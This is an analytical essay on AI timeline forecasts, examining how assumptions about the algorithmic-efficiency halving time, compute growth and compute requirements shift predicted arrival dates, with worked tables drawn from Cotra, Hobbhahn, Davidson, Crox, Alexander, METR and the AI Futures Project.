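A trend forecast can still be wrong when the halving time cancels out. The largest source of error at the moment is probably the choice of which years to extrapolate from. Epoch AI finds that growth in the top index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning"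 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't establish how fast progress will be. The three measures also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

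The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that the faster pace would not last. Developers had begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and they could increase that spending much faster than their total compute while it was a small part of the budget. The post predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction, probably in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate did not yet show a slowdown, with time horizons still growing tenfold a year.

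### When compute slows

The split between compute and efficiency starts to matter again as soon as one of them departs from its past rate. Take the milestone that is three years away on trend, and suppose that compute growth halves, from 0.60 OOMs a year to 0.30. Physical compute now doubles each year instead of quadrupling. Suppose also that efficiency gains carry on exactly as before. Progress then continues at

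(0.30 + 3.61/H) / (0.60 + 3.61/H)

of its former rate. The table gives the result at each test value, along with what happens if compute stops growing altogether.

| Halving time H (months) | Gap implied by the trend (OOMs) | Rate of progress after compute growth halves | Years to arrival, growth halved | Years to arrival, growth stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.3 | 61% | 4.9 | 14 |
| 14 | 2.6 | 65% | 4.6 | 10 |
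| 8 | 3.2 | 71% | 4.2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 77% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 88% | 3.4 | 4 |

Slowing compute growth delays arrival a lot if most past progress came from compute, but only a little if most came from efficiency. Even if compute stops growing entirely, the times to arrival differ by a factor of 3.5, compared with eleven in the earlier example, because a shorter halving time still implies a larger gap to close, which offsets part of the faster progress.

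Every result in this table assumes that efficiency gains continue when compute growth slows. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute, so having less compute might also slow those gains.

### A model in which efficiency depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues built this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon in November 2025. Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A:

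Y = F(A × C)

The second part describes how A grows, using a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which gives

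growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Efficiency improves steadily only while the supply of experiments keeps growing. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate and that rate halves, the rates of efficiency growth and total progress also halve once the model reaches a steady state.

In this model, efficiency growth is proportional to growth in experimental compute, so halving compute growth halves efficiency growth at any halving time H. A shorter H means that each increase in experimental compute produced a larger increase in efficiency, so the ratio λ/β must be higher. With compute growing fourfold a year, the ratio is about 0.3 at a halving time of 22 months and 3 at 2 months. The conclusion holds at any ratio, but only if the model is right about where efficiency comes from.

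Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of their model and made compute the only input to research because they found this plausible and it kept the mathematics simple. They also tried a version with human labour, using an outside estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and assuming that its staff grows by 60% a year. In this version, if compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, progress drops by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is surprisingly small, partly because compute still enters the calculation twice, through training and through experiments.

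#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If time horizons and compute both grew steadily, the function F should be a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute changes. If the model is right, a graph of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

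METR had not run its full evaluation on these models, so the researchers mostly inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level.

The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, too little for the largest to make the best use of its compute. When the researchers corrected for this, the figure rose to 95%. The slope was 0.454, so multiplying training compute by ten multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

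The fit is good over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers don't consider it decisive because it rests on two families and still shows a slight bend. The experiment also tests only the half of the model that describes how ability responds to compute when methods stay fixed. The 50% result depends on a shortage of compute slowing the discovery of better methods, which the experiment can't show.

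#### An efficiency estimate from time horizons

The slope does allow an estimate of H. A time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold a year. With a slope of 0.454, that takes roughly a 14-fold annual increase in effective compute. If physical compute grew about fourfold, efficiency must account for the remaining 3.5-fold increase. This matches the halving time of 6.6 months that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the full data (95% interval 2.3 to 12.5 months).

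This estimate covers all stages of training, unlike the reference study by Ho and colleagues, and it measures progress towards doing useful work. But it treats efficiency as what remains after subtracting compute, so an error in the slope directly causes an error in the halving time.

At the current pace, time horizons grow tenfold a year. With the same slope, that would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold, efficiency must improve about 40-fold, which means its halving time is just over 2 months. Efficiency may be improving that fast, or the slope may have become steeper, since neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 belongs to the generation of reasoning models behind the recent acceleration.

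#### The projected delays

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029 to 2030 rate. They also assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

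AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2029 if the old trend continues, but in 2033 if compute growth slows. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers make more of the progress toward them after compute growth has slowed.

Delays also grow if ability responds less and less to extra compute, as the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. With that bend in the model, AI that can do week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

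These dates assume the old 7-month doubling time, but progress has since been faster. At the current pace, models would reach month-long tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the delay would not apply. Neither the halving time nor the source of efficiency gains therefore makes much difference to a trend forecast for near milestones, but both matter for distant ones, which the slowdown would still affect.

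### Evidence on whether efficiency depends on compute

The record up to 2025 can't show whether efficiency gains depend on compute, because both grew throughout. A period in which research effort changed but compute growth didn't would help, and Anthropic may recently have provided something close to one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the reason. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance to researchers accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

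Doubling the rate of progress would take a very large change in H, the halving time in the arrival formula. Suppose H had been 8 months, with compute growing fourfold a year. For total progress to double with compute growth unchanged, efficiency gains would have to rise from 0.45 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, a halving time of about 2.4 months. This assumes that ability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. The doubling is also uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

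Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the result as evidence against strong bottlenecks. If experiments strictly limited research, extra labour from AI would have achieved little without faster growth in compute. The result therefore counts against the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which labour plays no part. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later, and he notes that scale-dependent gains could shrink once training runs stop growing.

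METR's finding concerns training compute, and a company can give its researchers more compute for experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to do so, because researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

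software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Greenblatt's equation, halving research compute while keeping labour the same would slow progress to 73% of its former speed. The speed depends on how much compute researchers have, so a company that froze both its compute and its labour would keep improving its methods at a constant rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same company would improve more and more slowly, because ideas keep getting harder to find and only a growing supply of experiments can make up for that.

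The disagreement is therefore largely about β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, and nobody has yet observed a leading developer working for long with fixed compute. Labour is also becoming more dependent on compute than either equation implies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Those agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a shortage of compute would now reduce the supply of labour as well.

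## Specific arrival years

People usually quote an AI forecast as a single year. That year is normally a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before it as after it. The claim to test is that transformative AI will arrive within two years of year X.

Several well-known forecasts provide a direct test of how the halving time affects the arrival date, because their authors or other researchers later recalculated the date with a different halving time. They usually changed other inputs too, so separating the effects takes some arithmetic. The milestones also vary, from transformative AI to AI that can replace a company's programmers, so a revised date is comparable only with earlier dates for the same milestone.

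### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast of the early 2020s. She released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, then worked out when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a system, so she based the requirement on comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed before humans evolved. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave most of the weight to neural networks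 that use roughly as much computing power as a brain, with a short, medium or long "horizon", which is how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Most that efficiency could gain by 2100 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 | 2 |
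| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 | 4 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 | 5 |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the anchor with the most weight was more than eleven orders of magnitude away. Cotra expected bigger budgets and cheaper chips to cover most of that distance, and better methods the rest. Her median for transformative AI was 2052. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance of arriving before the century ends, according to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*.

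#### Where the halving time came from

Cotra's main evidence on efficiency came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found a 16-month halving time for image classifiers. The most efficient classifier it examined, from 2019, took 44 times less compute to train than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

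That figure doesn't depend much on the details of AlexNet's training. AlexNet went through its training images 90 times, although it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which still gives a halving time of about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown said it was unclear, however, whether the result applies beyond image classifiers, and they found faster progress in translation and in the games Go and Dota.

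Cotra chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, slower than the 16 months. In a passage that Alexander (2026) reprints in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she argued that narrow tasks with simple scores probably improve unusually fast because many researchers work directly on the score, which nobody can do for transformative AI before it exists. She added that such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to want to change it.

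### Hobbhahn's variants

Two years later, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published three variants of Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He thought that Cotra had underestimated the rate of efficiency progress and had left out improvements in the software that makes AI chips useful.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, personal view | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
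|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Doubling time for hardware progress (years) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Computing power of the AI relative to a brain (median) | 10× | 0.6× | 0.3× | 0.1× |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 40% | 34% | 56% |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2028 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |
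| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2058 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn's personal view and his best guess use the same halving time, but their medians are five years apart. The table therefore doesn't prove that a shorter halving time alone brings the date forward by 16 years, from 2052 to 2036.

By a rough calculation, the shorter halving time probably accounts for no more than half of the 16-year shift. The middle of Cotra's range is 33 months, or 0.11 OOMs a year, and the middle of Hobbhahn's is about 17 months, or 0.21 OOMs a year. The difference adds up to 1.6 OOMs between 2020 and 2036. In his best guess, Hobbhahn also cut the computing power of the AI from ten times a brain's to a third of a brain's. That lowers the training requirement by at least 1.5 OOMs, because a smaller model uses less compute on each piece of data and usually needs less data. He also moved weight towards the anchors that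 require less compute.

Hobbhahn soon thought both the best guess and the aggressive variant were too slow. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. He had also dropped the assumption of slower hardware progress, the one change that made his dates later, because he had measured that progress using a high-precision number format that AI developers no longer rely on.

These models give the date when someone could afford the training run. Hobbhahn guessed that it could take up to four more years for the system to be built and have a transformative effect.

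### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy took its compute requirement from the same kind of biological comparison, but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, outlines the model. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of them, which adds to the labour available for research. More research makes training more efficient, which raises effective compute further.

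Davidson's model gave full automation in about 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year at first. That date depends largely on two inputs. The model assumed that AI able to do every economic task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2022 methods, and that AI able to do only 1% of those tasks would take about six orders of magnitude less.

In February 2025, the forecaster John Crox replaced two sets of inputs to Davidson's model. He first updated the growth trends to match Epoch AI's estimates that physical compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, which together make about 12-fold. In the model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that ratio and set research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives the threefold growth in efficiency (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

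Crox then lowered the requirement for full automation to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four OOMs less than Davidson had assumed. He judged that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which placed it well along Davidson's path from 1% to 100%, and he estimated the requirement from that point.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Compute and efficiency trends | late 2034 |
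| Requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The arrival year moves from 2040 to late 2034 because compute and efficiency both grow faster. Davidson's original settings had efficiency growing about 30% a year, or 0.11 OOMs, which leaves 0.28 OOMs for physical compute. Crox uses 0.48 OOMs for efficiency and 0.60 for physical compute. Efficiency therefore accounts for 0.36 of the 0.68 OOMs added, slightly more than half, or roughly three years of the five-to-six-year shift.

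Crox's view of what AI could already do had a larger effect. Lowering the requirement moved the date by eight years with the halving time unchanged. The share of research tasks a model can do is also much harder to measure than a trend in compute, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

He also sketched three scenarios, setting the growth rates by hand instead of running the full model:

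- In the central one, growth in compute and efficiency slows modestly and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028.
- In the conservative one, AI can do 1% of research tasks at the start, and the distance from there to full automation is eight OOMs. Efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, a halving time of about 20 months, and growth in compute falls to the same rate by the early 2030s. Full automation arrives around 2035.
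- In the aggressive one, AI can already do 10% of research tasks, the distance from 1% to full automation is 4.5 OOMs, and neither trend slows. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026.

The aggressive deadline is now weeks away, and the best public models still have time horizons of around a day on mostly software-related tasks. But missing that deadline would provide little evidence about the halving time, because Crox changed the other inputs too.

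### How much of Cotra's error came from efficiency

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, returned to it in February 2026. By then most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's median looked about twenty years too late. Alexander found that Cotra had forecast spending and chip prices well, and he attributed most of the error to the efficiency input. Efficiency had improved by about 200% a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had assumed 30%. Alexander thought that correcting this number alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

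The arrival formula can be used as a check. According to Alexander, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. With efficiency growing 1.3-fold a year, that implies about 2.8-fold annual growth in physical compute. Physical compute actually grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance to be covered from 2020 at twelve orders of magnitude.

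| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | OOMs per year | Years to close twelve OOMs | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (assumed) | 1.3× (assumed) | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 1.3× (assumed) | 0.67 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| 2.8× (assumed) | 3× (observed) | 0.92 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 3× (observed) | 1.03 | 11.6 | 2032 |

On these figures, Alexander is right. Correcting efficiency alone brings arrival forward by more than eight years, compared with less than four for correcting compute alone. Efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the missing growth.

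Crox's figures attribute a smaller share of the error to efficiency, slightly over half, although Alexander took much of his material from Crox. The two differ mainly about the original forecast. Crox has effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, while Alexander has 3.6-fold. Crox's lower figure implies that Davidson also badly underestimated compute growth, so efficiency accounts for less of the error. Their observed totals are closer, at 12-fold and 10.7-fold. They also disagree about Davidson's original median, which Alexander gives as 2043. Both sets of figures support the claim that efficiency was the largest single error in the growth rates, but only Alexander's safely support the claim that it was most of the error.

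The formula also gives 2042 for the original inputs, a decade before Cotra's actual median. It assumes steady growth, whereas Cotra expected spending to run into the limits of the world economy. She also gave a quarter of the weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which lie well beyond twelve orders of magnitude.

#### The ceiling on efficiency

Cotra also limited how far efficiency could improve, which Alexander's review leaves out. For the anchor with the most weight, the limit was three orders of magnitude. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it reaches that limit in a little over six years. Physical compute has to provide the other nine orders of magnitude, which it does in 2040 if it grows 2.8-fold a year. With the limit in place, the correct halving time would have moved the date from 2042 to 2040.

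Cotra would also have had to raise or remove her ceiling on efficiency gains to get an arrival year of 2033. Some evidence now suggests that the ceiling was too low. If the halving time was 8 months, efficiency improved by 2.7 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, nearly all the improvement she had allowed until 2100.

#### Why the estimate was so slow

Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance had become easy to match, with little left to gain, while work at the frontier could still improve a lot. This fits experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the same inventions saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

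The use of image classifiers can't be the whole explanation, because *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* also studied them and produced a faster estimate of 9 months. Its 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25 months, so Cotra's fastest halving time, 24 months, is near the slow end. She wrote her report in 2020, two years before that study came out, and had very little evidence to go on. She chose to adjust the halving time upward, but that explains only part of the error. With the original 16 months, no ceiling and compute growing 2.8-fold, the formula gives 2038.

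#### Objections to blaming one input

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to Alexander, rejects the idea that a good method failed because of one bad number. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to models using more compute when they answer, which Cotra's model did not cover. Training GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas earlier steps in the series were increases of about a hundredfold. If that is right, updating two growth rates gives a plausible date partly by luck. Alexander considers the change real but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

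The reply also explains that rough estimates work when their errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. An error in a halving time instead compounds, so over twelve years a fourfold error changes the estimated efficiency gain by a factor of more than 10,000. A halving time of 32 months makes training 23 times more efficient over that period, while one of 8 months makes it about 260,000 times more efficient.

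The compute requirement was also doubtful. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with 2020 algorithms and would have produced much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later.

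The arrival formula counts efficiency gains from a particular year. If the requirement actually described the algorithms of 2015, the forecast would omit five years of progress. At a halving time of 8 months, that progress amounts to 2.3 OOMs. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, including it would make arrival more than two years earlier.

### A sensitivity test is only as good as its range

Cotra gave readers tools for changing her inputs. Suppose a reader in 2021 had tested both ends of her halving-time range in the arrival formula, ignoring the ceilings. With twelve OOMs to cover and compute growing 2.8-fold a year, the milestone arrives in 2043 at a halving time of 42 months and in 2040 at 24 months. A difference of about three years hardly matters in a forecast that runs to the end of the century, so a sensible reader would have stopped examining the halving time.

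The same calculation gives 2040 with a halving time of 22 months and 2025 with a halving time of 2 months. The halving time only looked unimportant because Cotra's whole range was slower than the slowest value that now seems credible. When efficiency improves that slowly, it contributes little to total growth, so small changes in the halving time make little difference.

Cotra's final distribution covered most of the century but, as Alexander notes, still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. One reason, which Hobbhahn identified in 2022, is that the model used single values for the halving time and the rate at which compute gets cheaper. Its output therefore left out the uncertainty about both, and he concluded that it was overconfident. Alexander suggests that using distributions might have shown that the halving time was crucial. That would have worked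 only if the halving-time distribution had extended well below 24 months, and little published evidence in 2020 supported values that low.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

More recent forecasters have a better estimate of the halving time and rely on it less. The AI Futures Project, best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released the first version of its present model in December 2025. That version extended METR's time horizons to the point where AI could take over a company's programming. The milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This is a much lower bar than transformative AI.

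As in other trend forecasts, much of the halving time's effect on the arrival date cancels out, at least until compute growth slows or AI begins to speed up research.

The group had already made a large change to its dates before 2026. With typical inputs, its December 2025 model put a slightly stronger milestone about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI helping with research. The effect shrank partly because the new model corrected the old one's implicit assumption that efficiency gains never get harder to find. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in compute and staff, treating experiments as a limit on research, and various new estimates, mostly about time horizons. None of the five years came from a new measurement of the current halving time.

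The group then published three updates in 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways of estimating the requirement |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after METR released a new version of its measurements and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three working years to one. A shorter halving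 time may have contributed to the growth in time horizons, but the forecasters did not estimate a halving time.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly but changed how they set the requirement. Alongside time horizons, they now used AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster's date combines all three methods, with the most weight on uplift.

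The simplest uplift calculation uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI made programmers twice as fast, the gain above 1× was doubling every 5 months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20× speedup. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

The arrival date depends a good deal on the starting value. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04×, from a METR study. From that value, the gain must double almost nine times, and the date moves to spring 2030. The average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was 4×, which gives September 2027.

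The latest revision, in November, was the largest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) switched to a harder milestone, an AI researcher so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given this only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

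Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. Of the three revisions, this is the most clearly connected to efficiency, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lifland and colleagues used the estimate to work out how much AI was already speeding up research, then projected that forward in several ways. They did not replace one halving time with another. Most of the simple projections gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027.

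### The case for giving a date anyway

Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date in August. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what they would imply, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The comparison with *AI 2027* gave a similar period. If events continued at 75% of that scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

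Agreement between these methods is useful evidence because they have different weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, but it is easier to specify how much one would speed up programmers. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

The three methods aren't fully independent, though, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all of them and they all feed into the same model of how research progresses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs for it. His median was still more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, so the methods agreed more closely than the forecasters did.

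The authors also publish wide intervals, and anyone who quotes only the median leaves out most of the forecast.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's interval covers 43 years, partly because he added an allowance for mistakes in the model after a similar allowance had improved his earlier forecast. Even so, the group was surprised within three months. In its most aggressive model run in August, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as the group now infers from METR's report.

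A dated forecast is also easy to correct when its author publishes the inputs. Hobbhahn, Crox and Alexander could find particular faults in Cotra's and Davidson's models because both had shown how they reached their estimates. A prediction of only "advanced AI this century" would have been harder to prove wrong and much less useful to later forecasters.

### Verdict

The claim that transformative AI will arrive around a particular year is **not robust**. The table applies the arrival formula to the twelve-OOM gap that Alexander measured from 2020 and to Crox's central requirement, 5.3 OOMs beyond the best systems at the end of 2024. Both calculations assume that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and that AI does not speed up research.

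| Halving time H (months) | Arrival, twelve OOMs from 2020 | Arrival, 5.3 OOMs from the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 14 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 8 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 5 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2025 | 2027 |

With the larger gap, the earliest date has already passed and the latest is twelve years after it, so no single year is within two years of every date.

For the smaller gap, "around 2031" holds at every halving time except 2 months, which is unlikely for frontier progress. Errors in the halving time have less time to build up when the milestone is close. But the result depends on Crox's compute requirement, which he derived from a judgement about how much research AI could do in 2024. His conservative scenario puts the requirement at 10^35 FLOP, 2.7 orders of magnitude higher. That delays arrival by almost three years at a halving time of 8 months and by almost four years at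 22 months.

Dates that come from extending a trend in ability are **conditionally robust**. They stay the same at all five halving times as long as compute and efficiency both keep growing at their past rates. They can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the halving time. For example, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved forward by about two years between January and August 2026 without a new estimate of the halving time.

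## A substantial chance of transformative AI within decades

A government can decide whether to fund safety research without knowing the year transformative AI will arrive. A fair chance that it comes within a generation may be enough. The claim to test is that transformative AI has at least a one-in-four chance of arriving within 25 years, or by the end of 2051.

A one-in-four chance is a degree of belief, so it depends on a forecaster's beliefs about everything else that affects arrival. The test therefore fixes one forecaster's beliefs about the compute requirement and the growth of compute, and changes only the halving time.

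### The premises

Three premises support the claim. The first is that some finite amount of effective compute is enough to train transformative AI, using methods developed from today's. The second is that the requirement gap is not enormous. The third is that physical compute and efficiency keep growing for long enough to close that gap.

The usual argument that a finite amount of compute is enough starts from the human brain. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses an estimate that matching a brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years of a life. The largest training runs have already used about a hundred times as much. People become generally intelligent on a finite amount of computation, but they use a learning method that nobody knows how to copy, so developers can't use the figure to work out how much compute today's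 methods would need.

One argument that the gap isn't enormous starts from Cotra's evolution anchor, which is 10^41 FLOP with 2020 methods, 15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above today's largest training runs. Even if the computation needed halves only every 22 months, efficiency gains since 2020 have closed one of those 15 OOMs. A developer who had to use as much computation as evolution did would be about 14 OOMs short.

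Leading developers are adding compute faster than the chip industry can sustain for long, so a 25-year forecast has to include a slowdown in compute growth.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the gap lies between 3 and 15 OOMs and considers every value in that range equally likely. The forecaster assigns the other 20% to the possibility that no amount of effective compute would lead to transformative AI by this route. Suppose also that physical compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year (fourfold) for five years, then by 0.2 OOMs a year (about 1.6-fold).

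These numbers are illustrative, but the even spread follows Davidson's recommendation for anyone who has both a lower and an upper limit in mind. The distribution he used for most of his own work has a long tail, so forcing most of it under an upper limit pushes the probability towards the low end.

The 80% covers twelve OOMs, so each OOM of progress after the first three adds 6.7 percentage points:

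chance of arrival = (OOMs gained − 3) / 15, but never below zero or above 80%

At a halving time of 8 months, ten years add 4 orders of magnitude of physical compute and 4.5 of efficiency, for a total of 8.5. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 15 gives 37%.

| Halving time H (months) | OOMs gained in 10 years | Chance within 10 years | OOMs gained in 25 years | Chance within 25 years | Years until the chance reaches 80% |
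|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5.6 | 18% | 11.1 | 54% | 36 |
| 14 | 6.6 | 24% | 13.5 | 70% | 28 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 37% | 18.3 | 80% | 20 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 55% | 25.1 | 80% | 14 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 80% | 52.2 | 80% | 6 |

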